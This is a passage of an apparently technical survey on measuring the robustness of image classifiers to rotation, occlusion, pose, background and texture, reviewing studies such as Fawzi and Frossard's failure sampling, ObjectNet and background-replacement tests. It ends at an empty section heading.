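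Random search works well when failures are common. If a fraction $v$ of the range causes errors, $k$ random draws find at least one error with probability $1-(1-v)^k$. Ten draws find an error 89% of the time when 20% of the range causes errors, but only 10% of the time when 1% does. Most of the images Engstrom and colleagues tested had few harmful transformations, but a sizeable minority failed on 20% or more of the grid. This explains why ten draws lowered accuracy so much and the full grid lowered it further.

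A grid can only overestimate worst-case accuracy, because failures may lie between its points. The overestimate seems small for rotations and shifts. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly. But a grid is impractical for three black rectangles, because they have twelve parameters, and testing five values of each would require 244 million combinations per image.

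Worst-case accuracy can stay low while average accuracy improves. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the ImageNet network on random rotations and shifts, its accuracy on random transformations rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its accuracy under grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under grid search to 52.8%. Lost image content doesn't account for the failures, since a network trained and tested on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view had an accuracy of 15.4% under grid search.

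These networks are old, and newer models don't fail in quite the same way. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, whether two images showed the same object after a rotation or a change of scale. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on photographs and art but much worse on symbolic sketches, especially rotated ones. Size alone may not help, since *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that these models' robustness to visual corruption is not a function of their number of parameters. Comparing two images is a different task from labelling one, so neither result replaces a worst-case search on a current classifier.

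The main weakness of a worst-case search is that it treats every variation in the range alike. If the range ends at 30 degrees of tilt, a failure at 29 degrees counts in full even if the camera almost never tilts that far, and any failure at 31 degrees is left out.

### Sampling by prior and error probability

Fawzi and Frossard's 2016 method takes likelihood into account. It draws variations in proportion to their prior probability times the probability of an error,

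$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\big[1 - p(\ell(x) \mid T_\theta x)\big]\,p_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta \mid x),$$

where the bracket is the error probability, defined as 1 minus the confidence in the correct label, and $Z$ makes the total equal to 1. A variation comes up often only if it is reasonably likely and the classifier handles it badly.

To draw from this distribution, Fawzi and Frossard use the Metropolis algorithm, which dates from 1953. It takes a random walk through the nuisance space:

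1. Start from a random variation $\theta$. Transform the image, classify it, and multiply the error probability by the prior to get the weight of $\theta$.
2. Propose a candidate $\theta'$ by adding a small random number to each parameter, and compute its weight in the same way.
3. Divide the candidate's weight by the current weight. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the candidate. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
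4. Record the current position, even if it is the same as before, and return to step 2.

Suppose the current variation has an error probability of 0.1 and a prior weight of 1, and the candidate has an error probability of 0.8 and a prior weight of 0.5. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 4,$$

so the walk moves to the candidate, although the candidate is only half as likely under the prior. The opposite move has a ratio of 0.25, so the walk accepts it one time in four. This asymmetry makes the walk spend four times as long at the candidate as at the original position in the long run, which matches their weights.

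The constant $Z$ cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. $Z$ equals 1 minus the image's average robustness, and computing it exactly would require averaging over the whole nuisance space. The full algorithm also corrects for proposals that favour one direction, but with the Gaussian proposals that Fawzi and Frossard used, this correction cancels too. Each iteration requires one run of the classifier.

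A simpler alternative is to draw variations from the prior and keep each with a probability equal to its error probability. Fawzi and Frossard consider this much less efficient than Metropolis sampling, but its efficiency depends on the image. The simple method keeps a share $Z$ of its draws, so an image with an average robustness of 0.96 yields one sample for every 25 draws, which takes little computation. These samples are also independent of each other, unlike successive steps of a random walk. Metropolis sampling becomes worthwhile when the average robustness is very close to 1, or when the prior is hard to draw from.

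Sampling shows a range of failures. Networks labelled some of the sampled warped versions of a white wolf photograph "Arctic fox" or "Samoyed", and Fawzi and Frossard noticed that these versions tended to distort the nose. Networks labelled samples from a lampshade image as a sea slug, a necklace or a soap dispenser.

The weighting has a drawback, because a classifier can have low confidence and still be right. Suppose the error probability is 0.02 over 99% of the prior and 0.9 over the remaining 1%. The weights of the two regions are then 0.0198 and 0.009, so 69% of the samples come from the region where the classifier is right. Fawzi and Frossard discarded every sample that still had the correct label before showing the rest.

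Engineers who test self-driving cars and robots must also choose between searching for one failure and sampling many. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, argue that searches for a single failure tend to converge on the most extreme or most likely example. *RADIUM* (2024) makes the same objection. Its method samples disturbances weighted by prior likelihood times severity, and it found more varied failures than optimisation did. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) takes a newer approach, training a generative model to produce failures directly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) credits this approach with finding a diverse set of failures instead of isolated ones.

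Delecki and colleagues also point out that a plain random walk works poorly when there are many parameters. Their gradient-based sampler covered more of the failure space than the gradient-free methods they compared it with. This is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' findings, because a simulated car or pendulum probably responds more smoothly to disturbances than an image classifier does to rotation.

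### Checking whether the chain has explored enough

The sequence of positions in a random walk is called a chain. Given unlimited time, a Metropolis chain normally visits every region in the right proportion, but a short one may never leave the region where it started. Delecki and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve on which failures occur only more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. A single chain may sample one tail and never reach the other. When failures are scattered, like those Engstrom and colleagues found, small steps rarely cross the gaps between them, while large steps often land on harmless variations, which the algorithm usually rejects.

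One chain can look perfectly steady while it misses most of the failures. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, therefore recommend at least four chains with widely different starting points. The standard check, $\widehat{R}$, compares the variation across all chains with the variation within them:

$$\widehat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W + V}{W}},$$

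where $N$ is the number of draws per chain, $W$ is the average variance within a chain, and $V$ is the variance of the chains' means. Suppose one chain keeps the left edge of a box near pixel 60 and another keeps it near pixel 120, each with a standard deviation of 10. Vehtari and colleagues split every chain in half, so that a chain that drifts also fails the check. The four halves have means of 60, 60, 120 and 120, which gives $W = 100$, $V = 1200$ and $\widehat{R} \approx 3.6$. Chains that agree have a value close to 1.

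Vehtari and colleagues advise using a sample only if $\widehat{R}$ is below 1.01. They compute it on ranks because the older version failed to detect a chain with a third of the variance of the others. They also advise an effective sample size above 400, so that the dependent draws carry more information than 400 independent ones would.

When an image has several identical black boxes, the position of "box 1" is a poor quantity for comparing chains. Swapping two of the boxes leaves the image unchanged, so the position can differ between chains that produce the same pictures. The total covered area and the share of the nose that is covered stay the same regardless of how the boxes are numbered. No check can rule out a failure region that every chain has missed.

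### Black boxes over faces

Fawzi and Frossard applied their sampler to VGG-Face, a face recognition network from 2015. Each variation consisted of three black rectangles. The chain ran for 1,000 iterations, and each proposal moved every coordinate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. They removed the samples that VGG-Face still identified correctly and published three of the rest, picked at random, for each of a few celebrity portraits.

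Relatively small boxes were enough to change the predicted identity, and some of the errors were absurd, such as identifying Aamir Khan as Craig Robinson and Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. In many cases a fairly small box over the nose caused the error, so Fawzi and Frossard inferred that the network relies on the nose. They recommended using the sampler to find such weaknesses before deployment.

Their warning about intruders concerned fraudulent identification, but the experiment counted any wrong name as an error. The experiment therefore supports the warning for someone who wants to avoid recognition, but only weakly for someone who wants to pass as a particular person. The boxes were also perfectly black rectangles added digitally, not objects worn in front of a camera.

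### Whether the nose matters

The inference about the nose has weaker support than the finding that small boxes cause errors. It rests on a few portraits, and Fawzi and Frossard give no count for "many cases". They show only misclassified samples, so readers can see what the harmful boxes covered but not how often a box over the nose did no harm. Showing that the nose is special would require comparing the error rate for boxes that cover it with the rate for boxes of the same size elsewhere.

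Position is a further problem, because the nose in a centred portrait is near the middle of the image. If the corners of three boxes fall at random, at least one box covers the central pixel in 58% of arrangements. The figure is 52% for a point where an eye might be, 35% of the way across and 40% of the way down, but only 9% for a pixel near a corner of the image, a tenth of the way in from both edges. Chance placement can therefore explain why boxes cover the nose much more often than the edge of the hair or the background, even if none of these affected the network's output. It can hardly explain why boxes would cover the nose more often than the eyes.

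How much this matters depends on the prior. If Fawzi and Frossard really used the printed formula, $e^{-O/\sigma^2}$ with $\sigma = 2000$, the prior hardly penalised covered pixels, so the sampler barely favoured small boxes. Three random boxes cover 28% of the image on average, and samples chosen for causing errors would probably cover more. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the boxes as relatively small.

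The formula is plausibly a misprint. With $e^{-O/\sigma}$ and the same $\sigma$, a box of 45 × 45 pixels would have a weight of 0.36, and a box covering 28% of the image would have a weight below 0.001. A penalty that strong would produce small boxes. It would also strengthen the case that the nose matters, because a small box has to be in a harmful place to cause an error. If the formula is not a misprint, the sampled boxes cause errors but are not likely in any useful sense, and random placement becomes a serious rival explanation for why they cover the nose.

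The chain may also be too short. A random walk with steps of 5 pixels needs about 400 accepted moves to drift a typical distance of 100 pixels, so a chain of 1,000 iterations can cross the face only a couple of times. Three samples from one chain may therefore be near-copies of one result. The article reports neither several chains nor a convergence check.

A fairer test would take only as many classifier runs as the original chain. For each portrait, an evaluator could draw 1,000 random boxes of fixed size and compare the error rates by facial region. Repeating this with off-centre faces would separate the effect of the nose from that of the middle of the image.

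### Later evidence on facial regions

Results from even a well-controlled test with black boxes might not apply to real obstructions. Erakın, Demir and Ekenel (2021) argue in *On Recognizing Occluded Faces in the Wild* that artificial occlusions cannot represent the real problem, and they collected photographs of people wearing sunglasses or face masks. Their dataset can be used to compare the effects of covering the upper and lower face under realistic conditions. It can't isolate the effect of covering the nose, because a mask normally covers the mouth and chin too.

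The regions a network relies on also depend on how it was trained. *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition* (2019) describes a training method that makes a network's filters respond to small, separate areas and encourages them to pick up different visual cues. The resulting network was more robust to occlusion and recognised faces more accurately. So even if VGG-Face depends on the nose, a network trained differently may not.

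The adversarial spectacle frames that preceded the first universal patches fooled face recognition from around the eyes, so an attacker doesn't need to cover the whole nose. This doesn't show that the eyes are the most vulnerable region, because spectacles are inconspicuous, which is a good reason to choose them even if a patch of the same size would work better elsewhere on the face.

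## Measuring the effect of pose and background

Pose and background tend to vary together. A photograph of an overturned bus, for example, probably also shows a road accident. If a classifier mislabels it, the cause could be either the bus's pose or the unusual background. To measure the effect of one, an evaluator has to change it while keeping the other the same.

### Changing one factor at a time

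The most direct design uses pairs of images that differ only in the factor under test. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the classifier labels image $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For $M$ images $x_i$ and their altered versions $x_i'$, the effect of the change on accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[c(x_i') - c(x_i)\big].$$

Suppose turning 1,000 objects changes 60 of a classifier's predictions from correct to wrong and 20 from wrong to correct. Accuracy falls by 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.7 points. If the evaluator had instead compared two separate sets of 1,000 objects, with accuracies of 70% and 66%, the margin would be 4.1 points, and the same drop could be due to chance. Pairing the results by object reduces the margin because each object's difficulty cancels out.

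It is often impossible to take two real photographs that differ only in pose or only in background. The alternative is to choose the factors not being measured at random, so that they balance out on average. This requires more images, and it works only if no later step in the data collection undoes the randomness.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) applied the one-factor design to robot policies, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. In a simulator, it separately changed the object layout, the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background textures and the image noise. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm's starting position changed, but only to 92.4% with new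 background textures.

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only to 81.5%, largely because the policy made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed it to name a different object, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Insensitivity is desirable only for a nuisance variable, and even then it isn't enough, since a classifier that labels every picture "bus" is perfectly robust to the pose of buses. A test therefore also needs cases in which the correct answer changes.

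Tests that change one factor at a time also miss interactions between factors. Fei and colleagues define a measure for pairs of changes that is zero when their effects on the success rate multiply. For example, if a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time after either change alone, each change multiplies the success rate by two-thirds, so the measure is zero if the policy succeeds 40% of the time after both. A lower rate means the combination is harder than the separate results suggest.

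### Three ways to change the pose

The easiest way to change the pose is to warp the photograph. The evaluator controls the angle exactly and gets matched pairs of original and warped images. But a warp can only rearrange pixels already in the photograph. It can turn a picture of a bus upside down, along with the road and the sky, but it can't show the bus's underside. Alcorn and colleagues make this point about 2D rotations and shifts, which don't reveal the kind of failure they found by turning 3D objects. Warping the whole image also moves the background, and a rotation can push parts of the object out of the frame.

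An evaluator who renders a 3D model can turn the object to any angle while keeping the light, texture and background fixed. The main weakness of rendering is the reality gap, the difference between a rendered image and a photograph, which can cause errors unrelated to pose.

Photographs of real objects in assigned poses have no reality gap. But someone has to place each object by hand, so the poses are imprecise and the other conditions are harder to control.

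An unusual pose can also make the correct label ambiguous, whichever method produced it. A plate seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line, and a person might not recognize it either. Alcorn and colleagues consider classifying an object from an arbitrary pose to be an ill-posed task. An evaluator should therefore find out in which poses people can name the object before counting a classifier's answers as errors.

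### Rendered objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues generated each random pose by drawing three angles and three coordinates uniformly. They repeated the test in bright, medium and dark light. For the median object, accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between lighting levels, which is not small relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%.

To check the gap between renderings and real photographs, the researchers rendered each object from 36 ordinary views. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these images correctly, compared with 77.45% of the ImageNet photographs. This comparison somewhat favours the renderings, because the researchers had bought about 100 3D models and used the same evaluation to choose the best 30. It also covers only ordinary views. A separate test on ball-like objects gives better evidence. Turning a ball changes its appearance very little,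 and the classifier was far more accurate on balls than on other objects across the range of poses. If the rendering were the main cause of the errors, the classifier should have failed on the balls as well.

Orientation doesn't explain the whole 3.09%, though. Most of the correct labels came from positions close to the camera, so some of the errors are probably due to objects that were very small in the image. The prior also favours some strange orientations, because drawing three angles uniformly isn't the same as drawing orientations uniformly. A third of the draws are within 30 degrees of vertical pitch, as when a bus stands on its nose or tail, compared with 13% for uniformly drawn orientations.

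In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues changed one parameter at a time. For each object, they started from 100 random poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and tried 100 random values of that parameter.

| Parameter changed | Median error rate (%) | Typical smallest harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from camera | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
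| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69 | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83 | 8.02° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81 | 9.17° |

A hundred random angles are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the smallest changes that cause errors may be slightly smaller than those measured. The starting poses were random ones that happened to be classified correctly, and many of them probably had misclassified poses close by. The results therefore don't mean that tipping a bus by 8 degrees from its usual position causes an error. A test of ordinary driving would need to start from the views that are common in it.

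Gradient search worked better on 3D poses than on the 2D rotations that Engstrom and colleagues tested. Alcorn and colleagues estimated the gradient by making small changes to the pose, and their search reached a chosen wrong label with a median success rate of 92%, compared with 78% for random search. However, they chose easy targets, the 50 wrong labels that random poses produced most often for each object.

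They also report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence. But AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the high transfer rate is little evidence that the two networks share a weakness. Showing that two networks fail on the same poses requires comparing the transfer rate with this kind of baseline.

Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. This lowered its error rate on random poses of those objects to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven new objects of the same kinds was still 89.2%. The network had learned how the 30 objects look from many sides, and very little of this carried over to the new ones.

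### Controlled photographs

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided the reality gap by asking 5,982 online workers to photograph objects at home. A phone app assigned each worker one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations, and a view from above, from the side or from 45 degrees. It showed the pose as an animated box over the camera picture, because an example photograph might have influenced which chair or teapot the worker chose. The random assignments were meant to stop a classifier from using the background as evidence for the object, such as a kitchen for a teapot. The test set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

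Barbu and colleagues tested six networks published between 2012 and 2018. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet, and ResNet-152 labelled only 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. When they retrained the network's last layer on 64 ObjectNet photographs per category, accuracy rose only to 50%, so an unfamiliar style of photograph doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. In a preliminary test, seven people asked to say which objects were present were right about 95% of the time.

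ObjectNet's controls were imperfect. Workers could place objects only to within about 20 degrees, so the dataset can't be used to test changes as small as the 8 to 10 degrees in the rendering study. Some poses require a hand or a prop, which also changes the picture. Barbu and colleagues discarded about 48% of the photographs they received, for reasons such as being taken in the wrong room or showing a screen instead of the object itself, and they note that this can skew the distribution of poses.

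They then tried to divide the drop among the three factors. Within each category they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the accuracies at each rank over all categories, and they did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They argued that the values would be fairly uniform if the factors didn't matter.

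That argument overlooks sampling error. With four rooms and about 164 photographs per category, each room's accuracy on a category is based on about 41 photographs. At an overall accuracy of 29%, its standard error is about 7 points. Even if the room had no effect, the best and worst rooms would differ by about 15 points on average, because they are picked after seeing the results. The figure falls to about 13 if the categories differ substantially in difficulty, as they do here. The reported effect of the room could therefore be entirely due to chance. The same calculation gives about 10 points for three viewpoints, so part of the reported gap between viewpoints may be real. The effect of rotation is the hardest to judge, because with 50 rotations, each category has only about three photographs per rotation.

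The problem also affects the claim that accuracy mostly recovers when one keeps only the best conditions, since some conditions rank among the best by chance. Ranking the conditions on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid this. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't depend on any ranking, so the problem doesn't affect it.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised a different objection, that ObjectNet photographs often contain several objects, so a classifier that labels the table under a banana isn't really wrong. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside them. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points in his own tests and was 10 to 15 points above the published results. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

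Cropping enlarges the object as well as removing its surroundings, so Borji's accuracy gain doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone. The gain does suggest that scene complexity and object size contributed to the original drop, along with pose. Even on the cropped images, accuracy was well below the ImageNet level. Borji also considered many of the photographs hard for people, which is difficult to reconcile with 95% human accuracy, but he calls this part of his analysis somewhat anecdotal.

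### Rotation and viewpoint in newer models

The networks in these tests date from 2018 or earlier. Tests of vision-language models from 2026 use different rotation tasks, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models were asked whether an object had rotated, and they were right 84.2% of the time on average. On two tasks about the size of the rotation, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2%. Guessing would give 33.3% on those two tasks, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%.

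*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can match a scene with another view of it. None of the fourteen open-weight models tested scored above 31% when the viewpoint moved by 45 degrees or more, where chance is 25%. Larger models did no better after a change of viewpoint. From the smallest to the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% when the viewpoint stayed the same, but fell from 29% to 20% when it changed. Not all current models fail this test, however. After a change of viewpoint, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 15% on scenes with one landmark to 75% on scenes with six.

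A model's bias towards one answer can also distort such results. When Qiu and colleagues used written characters in their rotation test, the models were nearly always right when the correct answer was "no" but often wrong when it was "yes". On matching pairs of Times New Roman letters, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 53.42% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.63%. Averaging over matching and non-matching pairs would hide the size of the bias towards "no".

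None of these tests measures whether a model can name an object in an unusual pose. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) comes closer, reporting that models can recognize images rotated by 180 degrees, although they can't reliably predict from the upright image what the rotated one will show. This suggests that rotating an image in its plane doesn't by itself make recognition much harder for these models. It doesn't show whether they would recognize a bus from below, and a model could recognize the bus without being able to estimate how far it had turned. Repeating the rendering study with current models would show directly whether they recognize objects in unusual poses.

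Robot policies still depend strongly on viewpoint. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved a simulated robot's front camera and left its other camera in place. A policy called π0.5 succeeded 92.4% of the time after small shifts and 45.0% after large ones. Retraining it on many camera positions raised the rate after large shifts to 86.2% but lowered the rate after small shifts to 87.6%. A classifier might lose less accuracy, because a robot's actions depend as much on where an object is as on what it is.

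### Removing and replacing the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the best-known set of background tests. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made seven altered versions of each image. Some versions lack the object, one lacks the background, and others put the object on a different background.

Removing the object shows how much a classifier can infer from the background alone, but the hole can also reveal information about the object. An object-shaped hole preserves the outline, and even a rectangular one reveals the size. In one version, Xiao and colleagues filled the rectangle with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. They decided against a generative network because it might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. A little information about the object still remained. A network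 trained only on objects against black, which had therefore never seen a natural background, scored about 23% on images without objects, where guessing would give 11%.

Replacing an image's background requires cutting out the object, which can leave rough edges and traces of the old scene. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the cutting rather than the new background. To control for this, Xiao and colleagues made a version in which the new background comes from another image of the same class. It has the same cut-out edges as the version with random backgrounds, so the difference in accuracy between the two, which they call the background gap, isolates the effect of a misleading scene.

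The following figures are for ResNet-50, which they tested both as trained on all of ImageNet and as trained on the nine classes only.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet (% correct) | Trained on nine classes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a random background | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

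The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy fell by 19.9 points, from 96.2% to 76.3%, but it had already fallen by 13.9 points in the control, where the new background came from an image of the same class. The background gap is therefore 6.0 points rather than 19.9. Some of the 13.9 points may be a real effect of context, since a dog pasted into another dog's garden can have the wrong size or lighting, but the comparison can't separate this from damage caused by cutting out the dog.

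The two versions of the network are almost equally accurate on the original images, but the one trained on nine classes classifies far more images correctly from the background alone and has a background gap of 14.3 points. The same pattern holds for the other networks. Those trained on ImageNet scored 12 to 21% on backgrounds alone and had gaps of 6 to 14 points, while those trained on the nine classes scored 42 to 46% and had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Networks with similarly high accuracy on ordinary test images can therefore differ widely in how much they depend on the background.

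Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap. Training on finer categories reduced it by only 2.3 points, and a larger training set had no noticeable effect. Scoring may also contribute, because the nine classes cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An ImageNet-trained network could give a picture of an empty meadow a label outside all nine, whereas the other network can only output one of the nine.

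They also estimate that networks trained on the original nine-class images need the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. This figure is probably too high, because it includes every image that a network classifies correctly in its original form but incorrectly when the object is placed on a random background. Some of those errors are caused by cutting out the object.

### Searching for the most harmful background

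Testing with random backgrounds measures average robustness. To test the worst case, Xiao and colleagues looked for backgrounds that make the classifier ignore the object and output the background's class. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52% of non-insect objects "insect", and 66.55% of non-insect objects were labeled "insect" on at least one insect background.

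The 87.5% figure is possible even if very few backgrounds fool the classifier. The test set has 450 images per class, so the eight wrong classes provide up to 3,600 backgrounds. If one background in a thousand fooled the classifier, a search through all 3,600 would find at least one in 97% of cases. The best insect background is more troubling, because that single scene fooled the classifier on about half of the objects. An attacker could reuse such a scene without knowing which object would appear in it.

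This kind of search is especially likely to pick out ambiguous images. If a flower background still contains a second insect, "insect" is a reasonable answer. Xiao and colleagues removed test backgrounds in which they could still see an object of the original class, but any they missed will tend to rank near the top, so anyone who repeats the search should inspect the highest-ranked backgrounds again.

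The ImageNet-trained networks that were more accurate on ordinary images were also more accurate on backgrounds alone, but their accuracy improved faster on images with misleading backgrounds. If the trend continued after 2020, newer classifiers would have smaller background gaps. The robot results from 2025 show that we can't assume this for every kind of model. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when background textures changed, but the older OpenVLA lost 51.2 and another policy, WorldVLA, lost 64.6.

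### Whether classifiers use context too little

Xiao and colleagues found that networks depend on backgrounds so much that a misleading background can make them misclassify a clearly visible object. Fawzi and Frossard seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that networks probably don't make enough use of context. They based this on a warped image of a lampshade that networks labelled as a sea slug. They argued that a warp can change the shape of a lampshade but can hardly make a living room look like a sea bed.

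The two findings are compatible because a background can influence a decision without determining it. For an image of a lampshade, take the score for "lampshade" minus the score for "sea slug", so that a positive difference gives the correct label. Suppose this difference is the sum of a part from the object and a part from the background, and that a living room adds 1 while a sea bed subtracts 1.

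- A clear lampshade contributes 3. The total is 4 in the living room and 2 on the sea bed, so the label is correct in both.
- A dim lampshade contributes 0.5. The total is 1.5 in the living room and −0.5 on the sea bed, so the background decides the label.
- A warped lampshade contributes −2. The total is −1 even in the living room, so the label is wrong although the background supports the correct one.

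A background test would detect the dim lampshade, which would suggest that the network depends on context. Fawzi and Frossard's search would find the warped one, which would suggest that the network uses context too little. Real networks don't add up object and background this neatly, but the example only requires the background to have a moderate influence. That is true of ImageNet-trained networks, the kind Fawzi and Frossard tested. Their accuracy is low when they are given only the background, and a misleading background lowers their accuracy by 6 to 14 points.

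An older experiment also found a moderate influence. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Current Convolutional Architectures’ Ability to Manage Nuisance Location*, Karianakis, Dong and Soatto (2016) cropped ImageNet photographs to the object plus a rim of varying width. They counted an error when the correct label wasn't among AlexNet's five most probable. A narrow rim gave a lower error rate than either whole images (19.96%) or tight crops (20.41%), but the error rate rose quickly as the rim grew. Whole images and tight crops had similar error rates because the benefit of a little context and the harm from more clutter nearly cancelled out.

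Borji's crops had a much larger effect, probably because ObjectNet objects appear in randomly chosen rooms with other objects around them, whereas the surroundings in ImageNet tend to match the object. Context that resembles the training images helps a classifier, and other context can mislead it.

Fawzi and Frossard's evidence is too limited to establish that networks use context too little. They relied on a few images that they had selected because the networks got them wrong. Their warp also distorted the whole picture, so it may have made the background harder to recognize as well as the lampshade. A direct test would warp only the object and place it on a matching background, a random one and a plain one. If absurd labels were equally common on all three, the network would not be using context in the cases where it could help most.

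Even then, greater use of context wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. It might prevent the sea slug error, but it would make a boat in a car park harder to recognize. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of relying less on context by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. On random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original images, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the object. But it was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is usually a helpful clue.

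## Measuring reliance on texture

An evaluator can't separate an object from its texture as easily as from its background, so researchers have mainly used two other procedures to measure reliance on texture. The cue-conflict test gives an object the texture of another class and records which of the two classes the network predicts. The suppression test weakens the texture and records how much accuracy the network loses. ResNet-50 strongly favours texture in the cue-conflict test, but in the suppression test it loses far more accuracy when small shapes are disrupted than when texture is weakened.

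### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made their cat with elephant skin by style transfer, a procedure that redraws one picture with the colours and fine patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects on a white background with 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so for their textures they used pictures of many such objects side by side, such as bottles. Of the 1,280 images they produced, 1,200 combine two different categories.

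If a network labels $n_s$ of these images by shape and $n_t$ by texture, its shape preference is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Only answers that match the image's shape or its texture are counted. ResNet-50 chose the shape in 22.1% of these answers and the texture in the other 77.9%. AlexNet chose the shape in 42.9%, and people did in 95.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue to the class. This network chose the shape in 81% of counted answers, so the preference for texture comes from the training data and not from the network's design.

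A network's shape preference is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the network recognizes either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape preference as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The paper also found that the results depend on which labels are permitted. When convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When only a preselected set of labels counted, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Going by these averages, texture's share of the answers that matched either cue is 84% with all labels and 60% with the restricted set.

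### Three objections to cue conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the texture in these images isn't pure, that there is too much of it, and that the test steered people towards shape.

The texture isn't pure because style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of outline. An image that combines a boat's shape with a chair's texture contains recognizable parts of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those parts. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. This shows that the textures are unclear to people, but not necessarily to networks. Geirhos and colleagues had used only source photographs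 that all four of their main networks labelled correctly.

One objection is that style transfer adds texture to the whole picture, including the background. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested the effect of this in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* by fading the background to white in steps. At each step, they checked whether a network's internal description of an image was closer to that of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50 favoured shape in about 2% of comparisons with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white one. The pattern was very similar when they used the original labelling procedure.

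The background therefore has a large effect, but the amount of texture may not be the only reason. A white background also gives the object a crisp outline, so fading the background strengthens the shape as well as removing texture. An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a strong shape preference in the same comparison, possibly because objects with the same shape covered the same pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues addressed this by placing the objects at random positions, and the networks still favoured shape.

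The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Geirhos and colleagues told one group to ignore shape and choose the texture, and even this group substantially favoured shape. This control doesn't rule out the icons' influence, since they were part of the general procedure. But any such influence would affect only the human figure of 95.9%, not ResNet-50's preference for texture.

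### The suppression test

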